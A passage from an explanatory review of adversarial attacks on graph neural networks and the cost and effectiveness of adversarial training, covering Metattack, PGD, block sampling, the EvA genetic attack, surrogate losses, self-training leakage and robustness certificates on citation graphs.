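Quadratic memory can in principle be avoided. In a GCN, the gradient for a pair of nodes can be computed from a few vectors for those two nodes, so a program could process the pairs in blocks and keep only the most promising ones. The projection would help because it usually sets most variables to zero, although Geisler and colleagues note that this isn't guaranteed.

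Geisler and colleagues mention an earlier attack that saves memory by partitioning the graph, but its running time still grows with $n^2$. For the arXiv graph, with 256 numbers per message, covering all pairs would take about 7 trillion multiplications per layer. A fast graphics card could do that in only a second or two, so memory is the tighter limit at this size. For Products, the same calculation would take about 200 times as long, and the search would repeat it at every iteration. Geisler and colleagues avoid quadratic memory and time by using block sampling, which considers only a small random set of pairs at a time.

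### Differentiating through training

Everything so far has assumed fixed weights. In a poisoning attack, the weights themselves depend on the flips. Metattack, which Zügner and Günnemann introduced in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019), includes this dependence in the gradient. Suppose the victim trains for $T$ steps with learning rate $\alpha$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t,A)$$

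The attacker wants to raise a loss $L_{\text{atk}}$ after training. The graph affects this loss directly, because the trained model runs on it, and indirectly, because it has shaped the final weights $\theta_T$. The total gradient, called the meta-gradient, is

$$\frac{dL_{\text{atk}}}{dA}=\frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}$$

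To get the last factor, Metattack works backwards through the training run from $\theta_T$ to $\theta_0$. Each training step contains a gradient, so the calculation involves second derivatives. Metattack also has to keep the weights from every step in memory, along with the $n$-by-$n$ gradient.

As Jin and colleagues describe, Metattack then gives each pair the score

$$S(u,v)=\frac{dL_{\text{atk}}}{dA_{uv}}\,(1-2A_{uv})$$

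and flips the pair with the highest score, provided that the change passes tests similar to Nettack's. The second factor reverses the sign for existing edges, which the attacker can only remove. Since each meta-gradient yields just one flip, the attack needs a new one for every unit of budget. With 399 flips on Cora-ML and, say, 100 training steps, it has to differentiate through 39,900 steps. The dense search of Xu and colleagues computes 200 gradients.

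Zügner and Günnemann also proposed approximations that need less computation and memory. One uses only the gradient after training and ignores how the weights would have responded to the flip. Another adds up the gradients seen during training, which shows the direction in which the training loss rose most on average. Because it keeps a running sum, it doesn't have to store all the earlier weights, and it needs no second derivatives. Zügner and Günnemann cite evidence that an approximation of this kind performs about as well as the exact calculation. But even these approximations need a gradient for every pair of nodes.

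Xu and colleagues avoided differentiating through training. Their min-max attack alternates between 20 steps that improve the model's weights and one projected step that changes the edge flips, so it needs only the current weights. On models retrained this way, it caused an error rate of 30.8% on Cora, compared with 29.6% for Metattack. On Citeseer, the better of its two versions caused an error rate of 39.6%, compared with 39.7% for Metattack. Xu and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't quite fair, because the retrained weights may not be the best available.

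Later work has also tried to improve the quality of the meta-gradient. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) found that the meta-gradient is biased towards edges around the training nodes, and tested two versions of a correction. One needed 4.1 times as much computation per flip as Metattack, and the other needed only 1.1 times as much. The paper gives Metattack's running time as proportional to $(n+m)T$. That formula fits $T$ steps of ordinary training on the existing edges but doesn't cover scoring all the missing ones, which is why it seems to contradict the quadratic growth.

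### Where the limit lies in 2026

In recent papers, the practical limit for gradient search over edges still falls between PubMed and the arXiv graph. In *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran Metattack on PubMed but call it computationally infeasible on the arXiv graph, where they used block sampling instead.

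Defences that optimise the adjacency matrix have the same memory problem. One such defence, ProGNN, learns a cleaned-up graph while it trains the model. On PubMed, Jia and colleagues measured 17.5 GB of memory and 7,340 seconds for ProGNN, compared with 1.5 GB and 2.3 seconds for an ordinary GCN. Geisler and colleagues reported a similar memory use, 20 GB, for a dense attack on the same graph. ProGNN ran out of memory on the arXiv graph. It would have needed about 1.3 TB, if we scale the PubMed figure by the square of the number of nodes.

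For some graphs, the memory needed grows even faster than the square of the number of nodes. Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, study networks of bank accounts in which every payment is a separate edge, so two accounts can share many edges. Their attacker redirects payments to other accounts. With $m$ payments and $n$ accounts, a full gradient search needs about $m \times n$ scores, one for each combination of a payment and a possible new recipient. Heijmans and colleagues consider this infeasible in memory for real-world graphs. The smallest of their four synthetic money-laundering datasets has 515,088 accounts and 5,078,345 payments, so the search would need 2.6 trillion scores, or about 10 TB at 4 bytes each.

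On the same dataset, however, a full search needs little memory if the attacker is realistically limited. In their main experiments, Heijmans and colleagues assume that launderers can redirect only their own illicit payments, and only to accounts involved in laundering. The test period contains 1,611 such payments, and there are 6,357 such accounts. This leaves about 10 million combinations, whose scores fit into 41 MB, so the attack can consider them all at once without sampling. The defender can apply the same restriction during training, because the labels on past payments show which accounts were involved.

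## What does it cost to repeat the search at every training step?

Adversarial training runs the inner search again before every weight update, so a search that fits in memory can still take too long. Let one pass mean running the model once on the graph and working backwards to get gradients. If training makes $T$ weight updates and each search takes $K$ gradient steps, the total cost is

$$\text{cost} = T\,(K+1)\,c$$

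where $c$ is the cost of one pass, and the extra 1 stands for the pass that updates the weights. In ordinary training $K$ is zero. Its passes are also cheaper, because they use only the existing edges.

### One attack, or a thousand

Testing a finished model requires running the attack only once. In *Towards an Efficient and General Framework of Robust Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) timed the 200-step PGD attack of Xu and colleagues at about two and a half minutes on Cora, a graph of only 2,708 papers. That is practical for a single test, but training with a full attack at each of 1,000 weight updates would take about 41 hours at the same speed.

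Researchers therefore use a shorter attack for training than for testing. The next table compares three set-ups, with totals calculated from the formula. One set-up is a baseline trained with PGD on edges, from *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2022).

| Set-up | Weight updates | Attack steps per update | Total passes | Attack steps in the test |
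|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2019 | 1,000 | 20 | 21,000 | 200 |
| Li and colleagues, PGD baseline | up to 200 | 10 | up to 2,200 | 100 |
| Gosch and colleagues, 2023 | up to 3,000 | 20, plus 20 on validation nodes | up to 126,000 | 400 |

Gosch and colleagues' total is so high partly because they also attack the validation nodes, which doubles the number of passes. Training can end much earlier, because they stop when the validation loss hasn't improved for 200 updates.

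A shorter attack usually finds a less harmful graph, so the model trains against a weaker attack than it will face in testing. Gosch and colleagues partly compensate for this by making each training step 20 times as large in their attack with local budgets.

Training fewer weights doesn't remove the computation needed for each search. *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting* keeps a pre-trained network fixed and trains only a small set of added parameters, called prompts. Each search still takes $K$ gradient steps on the edges and features, and each step requires backpropagation through the whole network.

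### The first adversarial training on edges

In their 2019 experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GCNs on Cora, with 140 labelled papers, and on Citeseer, with 120. They doubled the number of hidden units from 16 to 32 to give the model more capacity, following Mądry and colleagues' work on images. The attacker could add or remove edges, up to a total of 5% of the number in the graph. As written, the training algorithm doesn't round the result of the search to whole edges, so the weight update uses a graph with fractional edges.

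Ordinary training needed 200 updates, while adversarial training needed 1,000 updates with 20 attack steps each. Counting one pass per update and one per attack step, adversarial training took 21,000 passes, 105 times as many as ordinary training.

Each pass also takes more arithmetic when the adjacency matrix is dense. On Cora, the matrix adds 0.5 million multiplications to a forward run in sparse form and 286 million in dense form. The total grows by a smaller factor, because multiplying the word features by the weights takes about 124 million multiplications in either case if the program stores the features in full. A dense run therefore needs about 3.3 times as much arithmetic as a sparse one, and the whole training needs about 340 times as much as ordinary training. On PubMed, which has seven times as many nodes, a dense run would need about 43 times as much arithmetic, and the same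 training schedule would need more than 4,000 times as much as ordinary training.

With the search repeated at every training step, the error rate under attack fell from 28.0% to 22.0% on Cora and from 36.0% to 32.2% on Citeseer. Error rates on the clean graphs barely changed, from 18.2% to 18.1% on Cora and from 28.9% to 28.7% on Citeseer. Gosch and colleagues later argued that most of the gain under attack came from information about the clean test nodes leaking into training.

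Xu and colleagues also varied the budget in training and in the attack. The table shows the error rates on Cora, in percent, with one row for each trained model.

| Budget in training | No attack | Attack at 5% | Attack at 10% | Attack at 15% | Attack at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 18.1 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 36.7 | 40.2 |
| 5% | 18.2 | 22.0 | 32.1 | 36.2 | 40.1 |
| 10% | 19.0 | 23.9 | 26.4 | 33.4 | 36.3 |
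| 15% | 20.2 | 24.8 | 27.7 | 29.7 | 36.3 |
| 20% | 21.3 | 26.5 | 31.0 | 32.9 | 33.5 |

For every attack budget, the best model is the one trained at that budget. Training at 5% hardly helps against an attack of 10%. Training at 20% raises the error rate on the clean graph by about three points and gives little protection against an attack of 5%. Xu and colleagues recommend 10% as a compromise. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's budget may have to train several models and compare them, and training at all four budgets takes 84,000 passes.

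### Greedy search instead of relaxation

A year later, Xu and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed for the inner search by dropping the relaxation. They proposed two greedy attacks, only one of which avoids gradients.

The first, Greedy Topology Attack (GTA), computes a gradient for every pair of nodes in the current graph, flips the $n$ most promising pairs at once, and repeats until it has used up the budget. Because it only adds or removes whole edges, it needs no projection or rounding. But the gradient is as dense as before, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge may make GTA infeasible on extremely large graphs.

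The second attack, ZO-GTA, flips $n$ random pairs and runs the model forward. If the loss rises, it keeps the flips; otherwise it reverses them and tries another random group. It never needs a gradient for the missing edges, so the program can store the graph in sparse form, but nobody knows in advance how many groups it will have to try.

| Error rate under a 5% attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
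|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18.2% | 28.9% | 16.9% |
| DICE (random, but uses the classes) | 18.9% | 29.8% | 17.4% |
| ZO-GTA | 24.9% | 33.1% | 18.8% |
| GTA | 25.8% | 35.2% | 19.3% |
| PGD with cross-entropy loss | 28.0% | 36.0% | not feasible |

Both greedy attacks are weaker than PGD. ZO-GTA does surprisingly well for a method that only accepts or rejects random groups of flips. Xu and colleagues list PGD as infeasible on PubMed, although Geisler and colleagues later ran a dense attack on that dataset.

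A single attack on Citeseer took 36 seconds with GTA and 21 with ZO-GTA. The paper gives no training times, although it describes the training method as needing significantly less computation. The formula gives reason to doubt this. With the chosen value of $n$, GTA computes about 20 gradients per attack. That is a tenth of the 200 steps in a PGD test attack, but the PGD training of 2019 also used only 20 steps per update. Over 1,000 updates, both methods need about 21,000 passes. GTA still avoids the projection, but that probably takes little computation compared with a dense gradient.

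Xu and colleagues tested the defence only on Cora and only with GTA as the training attack. The model trained with GTA had an error rate of 20.4% under GTA and 22.7% under PGD, compared with 20.8% and 22.0% for a model trained with PGD. GTA, the simpler search, therefore gave about the same robustness as PGD on this graph. The experiment doesn't show that either greedy attack makes training feasible on a large graph.

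### Do the shortcuts from image training carry over?

Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation for images, and researchers have found ways to reduce the number of forward and backward passes. One method, "free" adversarial training, uses a single backward pass through an image classifier to compute the gradients for both the weights and the pixels. It trains on the same batch of images several times in a row, updating both the weights and the perturbation each time, and goes through the training data fewer times to compensate. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* describes this as recycling gradients to eliminate the extra computation needed to generate adversarial examples.

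Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) tried this on graphs in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*. A graph transformer is a network in which each node can use information from all the others, not only its neighbours. The task was to recognise fake news from small graphs of retweets, to which the attacker could attach users from other graphs. The method made one of the transformers, Graphormer, much more robust, but a GCN gained little.

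But Foth and colleagues lost much of this saving. They ran separate passes for the two gradients because the attack and the training often use different loss functions, and because the attack needs fractional edges while they wanted to train on real graphs. They also had to attack the graphs in a batch one by one, because the attack steps are hard to run in parallel. Their training needs at least $2|\mathcal{B}|$ times as many model evaluations as normal training, where $|\mathcal{B}|$ is the number of graphs in a batch. For a batch of 32 graphs, that is at least 64 times as many. The amount of arithmetic grows much less, since each evaluation covers one graph instead of 32, but the graphics card can no longer process the graphs in parallel. Many graph transformers also use information about each node's position in the graph, which is normally computed once in advance but here has to be recomputed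 for every perturbed graph.

Some of these obstacles come from the set-up rather than from graphs themselves. In the 2019 method of Xu and colleagues, the attack and the training use the same loss and the same fractional graph, so one backward pass could in principle compute the gradients for both. A thousand updates would then take 1,000 passes instead of 21,000. But the attack would advance only one step per update, and each pass would still be dense.

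**Single-step attacks** set $K$ to 1. On the five papers, with a budget of two flips, a single-step attack picks the insertions 3–5 and 1–5, which have the two largest gradients. Together they raise the loss to 1.39, close to the maximum of 1.41, but they leave papers 3 and 5 exactly on the decision boundary, whereas the best pair of flips gets paper 3 misclassified. On real graphs the budget is often hundreds of flips, and a gradient computed on the clean graph doesn't account for how they affect one another. Xu and colleagues reduced the number of gradients in their greedy attacks from about 100 to 5 and found that the attacks got weaker as they made more flips per gradient.

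Li and colleagues use a single inner step, but they perturb the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a simplified version of the graph instead of its edges. This adds only two forward passes and one backward pass to each update. They describe the overhead of methods with several inner steps, including their PGD baseline, as dramatically high in comparison.

**Attacking only every few steps** would also reduce the computation. If the program searched at every fifth update and reused the perturbed graph in between, 20 attack steps would require an average of four passes per update. With the training pass, the total would be five instead of 21. But the model would probably adapt to the particular flips in that graph while other flips became more harmful. This could matter more for graphs than for images, because an image classifier trains on thousands of separately perturbed images, while a node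 classifier often has just one graph. Carrying the perturbation over from one update to the next, as in the 2019 method, is less risky because the attack can still correct it at each update.

**Warm-up** means training on clean data before the attacks begin. Gosch and colleagues start with ten clean updates, which avoids only 0.3% of the training attacks in a run of 3,000 updates. A much longer warm-up would avoid more, but the model might learn to depend on fragile edges and then have to unlearn this.

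### Mini-batches and the edges between them

Image classifiers train on mini-batches, small random parts of the training data, so the memory needed doesn't depend on the size of the whole dataset. This also works well for collections of small graphs. One dataset that Foth and colleagues attack, CLUSTER, has 12,000 graphs with 117 nodes on average. If all the graphs had the average size, they would contain about 82 million pairs of nodes that share a graph, while a single graph with the same total number of nodes would contain nearly a trillion pairs.

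A single large graph has no such natural divisions. Suppose a program splits the arXiv graph's 169,300 papers into random batches of 1,000 and searches for the worst flips within each batch. Only 0.6% of all pairs have both papers in the same batch. The search can't consider the other 99.4%, because the program hasn't loaded both papers together. In the five-paper graph, if papers 1, 2 and 3 form one batch and papers 4 and 5 another, the search misses the worst flip, inserting 3–5, which raises the loss to 1.23. The worst flip within a batch is deleting 2–3, which raises the loss to only 0.99.

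If the program drew new batches on each pass through the data, every pair of nodes would eventually share a batch, but a given pair would do so only about once in 169 passes. Loading every possible pair of batches together would cover all candidates in one pass, but it would take about 14,000 loads, and the running time would again grow with the square of the number of nodes.

Random batches also cut most of the existing edges, which harms ordinary training too. Putting closely linked nodes in the same batch avoids this, but it may be the worst choice for an attack. Linked papers tend to share a topic, so these batches would leave out many pairs of papers with different topics, and inserting edges between those pairs often does the most damage.

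Another option is to load the whole graph but search only the pairs that involve a node in the current batch. A batch of 1,000 papers in the arXiv graph has about 169 million candidate pairs, whose values take 0.7 GB. Memory grows with the batch size times the number of nodes. The time for a full round still grows with the square of the number of nodes, and the search misses indirect attacks through edges between nodes outside the batch.

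Using batches also changes the objective. Each batch gets its own perturbed graph, which makes the attack stronger because the attacker no longer has to find one set of flips that harms all the labelled nodes together. But the program has to divide the global budget among the batches in advance, while a real attacker could use all of it in one part of the graph. Block sampling, the method of Geisler and colleagues, avoids these complications by keeping the whole graph and running the gradient search on a small random set of node pairs, part of which it redraws at each step. It comes with no guarantee of finding the worst flips.

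## Does training on an approximate worst case make the model robust?

An inner search that misses the worst graph leaves the defender with less than the objective promises. Let $\hat G$ be the graph that the search returns for the weights $\theta$. Since $\hat G$ is one of the permitted graphs, its loss can't exceed the highest loss among them:

$$\sum_{i}\ell\big(f_\theta(\hat G)_i,\,y_i\big)\ \le\ \max_{\tilde G\in B(G)}\ \sum_{i}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,\,y_i\big)$$

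Each weight update reduces the loss on the approximate worst case. This loss is only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, so reducing it doesn't guarantee that the true worst-case loss also falls.

Testing has the same weakness. Robust accuracy is a model's accuracy under a stated attack with a stated budget, so a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. This problem is hardest to notice when training and testing use the same attack, because training removes the weaknesses that the attack can find but may leave others.

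Suppose the attacker can add or delete any one edge in the five-paper graph, but the defender's search tries only deletions. The search finds that deleting edge 2–3 gives the highest loss, 0.99. One weight update on the graph without that edge, with step size 1, raises the weight from 1 to 1.30 and lowers the highest loss the search can find to 0.90. But adding edge 3–5 still gives a loss of 1.20 and makes the model assign the wrong topic to paper 3. With any positive weight, the model classifies both labelled papers correctly after any single deletion. A test that uses only deletions would therefore give a robust accuracy of 100% on these two papers, when the true figure is 50%.

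### Losses that waste the budget

A search can go wrong because of the loss it uses. The attacker wants to lower the accuracy, but accuracy stays constant under small changes and jumps when a prediction flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gradient attacks therefore maximise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. If the surrogate is cross-entropy, the attack can waste much of a shared budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies. Geisler and colleagues observed this on PubMed with a budget of 1% of its edges.

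The slopes of the losses explain why, because more of the budget goes to nodes where the slope is steeper. The table shows these slopes for a node with two possible classes, and its columns show how far the wrong class's score is ahead of the right class's.

| Loss | −3 (confidently right) | −0.5 (barely right) | +0.5 (barely wrong) | +3 (confidently wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
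| Carlini–Wagner | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanh margin | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

Geisler and colleagues first required the attack's loss to ignore nodes that the model already misclassifies and, among the rest, to favour those closest to the decision boundary. Cross-entropy does not ignore misclassified nodes. The Carlini–Wagner loss, which is common in attacks on images, does not favour nodes near the boundary, so an attack could use its whole budget on nodes the model classifies confidently without changing any prediction. Masked cross-entropy leaves out the misclassified nodes and meets both requirements when there are two classes.

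A loss with both properties provably leads to the lowest possible accuracy if the attack goes through the nodes in order of the loss's slope. The proof assumes that the neighbourhoods of the attacked nodes don't overlap and that the number of edge flips needed to misclassify a node depends only on its distance from the decision boundary. Neither assumption is exactly true on a real graph.

In practice, masked cross-entropy made a greedy attack more than 200% stronger but barely helped PGD. Once PGD pushes a node over the boundary, the node stops contributing to the gradient. If the attack is over budget, the projection is then likely to shrink the flips that keep this node misclassified, and the node slips back. Geisler and colleagues solved this with the tanh margin:

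$$\ell=\tanh\Big(\max_{c\neq y} z_c - z_y\Big)$$

Here $z_c$ is the model's score for class $c$ and $y$ is the true class. The slope of the tanh margin is still large just past the decision boundary, so the attack pushes each node a safe distance beyond it before moving on to others. Gosch and colleagues use the tanh margin for both the inner search and the weight update.

### Damaging edges that gradients miss

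The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current graph, but flipping an edge is a full step from 0 to 1 or back, so the gradient only approximates its effect. In the five-paper graph, the gradient estimate for deleting edge 2–3 is a rise in loss of 0.07, while the actual rise is 0.11. For inserting edge 1–5, the estimate is 0.245 and the actual rise is 0.20. These errors don't matter here because the ranking of the flips stays the same, but on a real graph the gradient can have the wrong sign.

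In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases on Cora-ML by sampling pairs of edge flips that share a node. For every node, they found several flips that changed the loss in the opposite direction to the one the gradient predicted. They also found pairs of flips that each lowered the loss separately but raised it together, or the reverse. A gradient can't reveal these interactions because it estimates the effect of each flip separately.

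The EvA attack replaces gradients with a genetic algorithm. Each candidate is a list of node pairs to flip, no longer than the budget. The search starts with 1,024 random candidates and runs the model on each resulting graph. It keeps the best candidates and produces new ones by joining parts of two good lists. It then replaces about 1% of the entries with random node pairs that include a target node the model still classifies correctly. The search repeats these steps, from running the model to replacing entries, 500 times. Because EvA only compares candidates, it can use accuracy itself as its objective.

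Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared EvA with several earlier attacks, including PR-BCD and LR-BCD. PR-BCD, the block-sampling attack of Geisler and colleagues, has only a global budget, while LR-BCD, from Gosch and colleagues, adds local budgets. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary GCN on Cora-ML, which was 81.1% before any attack. The test papers were not in the training graph.

| Attack | Local budgets | 5% of edges | 10% | 20% |
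|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | no | 66.5% | 58.5% | 47.2% |
| EvA | no | 53.0% | 42.0% | 35.4% |
| LR-BCD | yes | 71.1% | 64.4% | 57.4% |
| EvA with local budgets | yes | 60.2% | 56.1% | 52.9% |

At a budget of 10%, PR-BCD overstates the GCN's robust accuracy by at least 16 points. The gap can be larger for other models. On a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, PR-BCD reduced accuracy to 39.9% at a budget of 15%, and EvA reduced it to 9.4%.

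More computation doesn't seem to close the gap. Akhondzadeh and colleagues gave PR-BCD more steps and blocks of up to four million node pairs, with no noticeable benefit, while EvA kept improving with larger populations and more rounds. They suspect that PR-BCD gets stuck in local optima. The results of an attack on single nodes fit this explanation. PR-BCD did better with one edge flip, but EvA did better from two flips on. With up to ten flips, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two.

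Much of EvA's strength also comes from its objective. With a conventional loss and no targeting of the random changes, the genetic search left the GCN with 76.9% accuracy at a budget of 10%. Accuracy fell to 68.8% when only targeting was added, to 48.3% when only the objective was changed to accuracy, and to 42.0% with both changes.

On the much larger arXiv graph, basic EvA was no better than PR-BCD. With a budget of 1%, accuracy was 66.9% under EvA and 66.3% under PR-BCD. Akhondzadeh and colleagues then split the target papers into groups and attacked each group in turn with its share of the budget, which reduced accuracy under EvA to 61.1%. Splitting the targets also made PR-BCD much stronger. Robust accuracies measured with a single run of PR-BCD over a graph of this size are therefore probably several points too high.

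Published results can show that an attack missed the worst case, even without a stronger attack for comparison. PR-BCD has the same global budget as LR-BCD but no local budgets, so it can choose any graph that LR-BCD can and should do at least as much damage. Yet Gosch and colleagues report that, with a budget of 25%, an ordinary GAT on Cora-ML has an accuracy of 33.1% under PR-BCD and 27.1% under LR-BCD. PR-BCD also does less damage than LR-BCD on Cora and Citeseer. In each case, PR-BCD must have missed a more damaging graph that LR-BCD found.

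### Do the gains survive a stronger attack?

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also ran EvA on adversarially trained models, including GPRGNN, a network with adjustable message passing. The training attack could change 20% of the edges, and the test attacks in the next table could change 10%.

| Model | Attack used in training | Accuracy under PR-BCD | Accuracy under EvA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | none | 58.5% | 42.0% |
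| GCN | PR-BCD | 64.1% | 49.1% |
| GPRGNN | none | 57.9% | 42.2% |
| GPRGNN | LR-BCD | 66.9% | 56.6% |

Accuracy under PR-BCD overstates how robust both models are, but not how much adversarial training improves them. The GCN trained with PR-BCD is 5.6 points more accurate than the ordinary one under PR-BCD and 7.1 points more accurate under EvA. For GPRGNN the improvements are 9.0 and 14.4 points, although its accuracy under EvA varied a lot between data splits. Training on an approximate worst case helped against an attack that wasn't used in training. Even so, the adversarially trained GCN gets more than half of its predictions wrong when EvA changes 10% of the edges.

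Training with EvA, the stronger attack, adds little robustness over training with LR-BCD. With a test budget of 5%, a GCN trained with EvA kept an accuracy of 57.9% under EvA, compared with 56.3% after training with LR-BCD and 53.0% after ordinary training. Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe the additional robustness as not significant. Training with EvA at its standard settings would also take far more computation. One attack runs the model on 512,000 graphs, so repeating it at each of 1,000 weight updates would take 512 million runs.

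### A perfect score from memory

Even a thorough search for worst-case edge changes can't fix an evaluation in which a model can score well by memorising. Gosch and colleagues show that in the transductive setting, where the test nodes are already part of the training graph, a defender can reach the optimum of the adversarial objective without any search. Their argument has five steps.

1. The defender has the clean graph $G$, including the features and edges of all test nodes, because the model trains on it.
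2. The defender takes any trained model $f$ and adds a program that discards whatever graph arrives at test time and loads the stored $G$ instead.
3. The combined model then makes the predictions $f(G)$ for every perturbed graph, so its error under attack equals its error on the clean graph.
4. No model can do better than its own clean error, because the attacker always has the option of changing nothing.
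5. If $f$ has the lowest possible clean error, the combined model also has the lowest possible error under attack.

Such a defence fails in the inductive setting, because the stored graph doesn't contain the new nodes or their edges. To classify a sixth paper in the five-paper example, the model has to use the links that arrive with it, which an attacker may have tampered with.

No published defence stored the graph in this way, but earlier adversarial training leaked information about the test nodes through self-training. A first model learns from the labelled nodes and predicts labels for all the others, and a second model then trains on both the known and the predicted labels. In a transductive test, the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, and the first model labels them using the clean graph. The second model therefore learns the predictions made for the test nodes before any attack.

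To separate the effects of adversarial training and self-training, Gosch and colleagues trained GCNs on Cora normally, with each method alone, and with both. Self-training produced most of the gain in robust accuracy. Adding adversarial training improved it only slightly more, and adversarial training alone could reduce robustness. They found the same pattern with other architectures, on Citeseer, and with a smaller training budget. This undercuts the results Xu and colleagues reported in 2019, since their method also used self-training.

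Gosch and colleagues showed how far memorisation can go by training GPRGNN on Cora with self-training and an attack that could make as many changes as the graph has edges. The model's accuracy was 82.0% on the clean graph and 81.7% after a PGD attack with the same budget. The most damaging of the other attacks of this size reduced it to 80.6%. The model had learned to match each node's features to the predicted label, and its predictions barely depended on the edges.

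### Results on nodes the model has not seen

Gosch and colleagues then repeated adversarial training in the inductive setting, with 20 labelled nodes per class. They held back another 20 per class for validation and 10% of the nodes for testing. They kept self-training because it can't leak information about the test nodes in this setting. The attacks are adaptive, meaning they target the particular defence, because they use the gradients of the model under test.

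The next table shows the results on Citeseer, averaged over three random splits. Both attacks could change 25% of the edges, and the adversarially trained models were trained against LR-BCD with a budget of 20%. Soft Median is a defence that makes each node less sensitive to outliers among its neighbours.

| Model | Training | Clean graph | LR-BCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | ordinary | 72.0% | 45.3% | 38.0% |
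| GCN | self-training | 73.1% | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| GCN | self-training and adversarial | 71.8% | 56.2% | 46.1% |
| Soft Median | ordinary | 72.9% | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| GPRGNN | ordinary | 74.2% | 50.8% | 45.9% |
| GPRGNN | self-training | 73.7% | 63.7% | 57.6% |
| GPRGNN | self-training and adversarial | 73.7% | 70.1% | 60.9% |

Under the LR-BCD attack, the ordinary GCN is 45.3% accurate. Accuracy is 10.9 points higher for the adversarially trained GCN, 16.2 points higher for Soft Median and 24.8 points higher for the adversarially trained GPRGNN. Gosch and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is a state-of-the-art defence.

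In the full comparison, adversarial training accounts for only 6.4 of GPRGNN's 24.8 points, while the architecture accounts for 5.5 and self-training for 12.9. For the GCN, self-training accounts for 9.2 of the 10.9 points. The comparison with Soft Median is also uneven, because that model had no self-training, and GPRGNN with self-training beats it even without adversarial training. Adversarial training might contribute more without self-training, but the inductive experiments don't include that combination.

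The arXiv graph is a cleaner test because all its training papers have labels, so self-training adds nothing. Adversarial training brings little or no gain there. After training with LR-BCD at a budget of 5%, GPRGNN's accuracy under an LR-BCD attack of the same size rose from 54.6% to 55.9%. Its accuracy fell from 54.0% to 53.4% under a PR-BCD attack and from 71.9% to 70.9% on the clean graph. Training with PR-BCD did worse. Under a PR-BCD attack on 10% of the edges, the adversarially trained model's accuracy was 44.4%, compared with 50.3% for the ordinarily trained model.

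Adversarial training worked better in other settings on the same graph. It raised the accuracy of APPNP, which spreads class scores with fixed PageRank weights, from 52.4% to 56.5% under a 5% LR-BCD attack, but lowered its accuracy on the clean graph by 2.4 points. Gosch and colleagues also report that training GPRGNN with a 10% budget doubled the number of edge flips an attacker needs to push its accuracy below that of a network that ignores the edges.

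Testing with an attack can only overstate robustness, so Gosch and colleagues also computed certificates, which guarantee a minimum. Their method takes a majority vote of the model's predictions on 100,000 random versions of the graph, each with 60% of the edges dropped and 1% of the missing edges added. It then identifies, with a small chance of error, the votes that no attacker could change with a given number of edge flips. On Citeseer, the vote was correct and provably safe against three edge insertions for 1.7% of nodes with an ordinary GCN, 44.1% with an ordinary GPRGNN, 62.0% with Soft Median and 69.1% with a GPRGNN trained with LR-BCD.

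These figures apply to the vote, not to a single run of the model, and they favour models that rely little on edges. In a graph the size of the full Citeseer, with 3,312 papers and 4,732 links, adding 1% of the missing edges adds about 55,000 random links. The vote will be correct only if the model can tolerate that much noise. An attacker can also reduce the number of certified nodes. On Cora-ML, Akhondzadeh and colleagues changed 5% of the edges and pushed the certified accuracy of an adversarially trained GPRGNN below the accuracy of a network without edges.

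### Why the architecture matters

A better search helps only if the model can use what the search finds. A GCN layer mixes a node with its neighbours in proportions that depend only on how many neighbours each has. Training can change how the layer processes the features but not these proportions. GPRGNN first computes class scores $H$ from each node's features alone and then combines them over up to ten steps:

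$$\sum_{k=0}^{10}\gamma_k\,\hat{A}^k H$$

The matrix $\hat A$ holds the same weightings as in a GCN, but training also sets the eleven coefficients $\gamma_k$, which control how much each distance counts. If attacks make direct neighbours unreliable, training can lower their coefficient so that the model relies more on the node's own features or on a wider neighbourhood.

The next table shows accuracy under an LR-BCD attack on 25% of the edges. Each cell gives accuracy with self-training alone, then with both self-training and adversarial training.

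| Graph | GCN | GAT | GPRGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 54.5% → 56.2% | 38.6% → 53.7% | 63.7% → 70.1% |
| Cora | 57.3% → 58.3% | 39.1% → 54.4% | 67.6% → 70.0% |
| Cora-ML | 55.8% → 59.4% | 31.5% → 59.2% | 65.5% → 74.4% |
| PubMed | 57.9% → 60.7% | 49.0% → 61.2% | 61.8% → 74.7% |

The GCN gains between one and four points. GAT improves the most on every graph except PubMed, but it starts so low that it ends no more than a point above the GCN and sometimes a few points below. GPRGNN is the best model on all four graphs. Its gains range from 2.4 points on Cora, which is within the variation between splits, to 12.9 on PubMed. All three models trained against the same kind of attack, so the quality of the search alone can't explain the differences.

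### Why local budgets matter

The set of permitted changes also determines what the model learns. When Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora-ML with only a global budget, many of the nodes that changed class had received more edge flips than they originally had neighbours.

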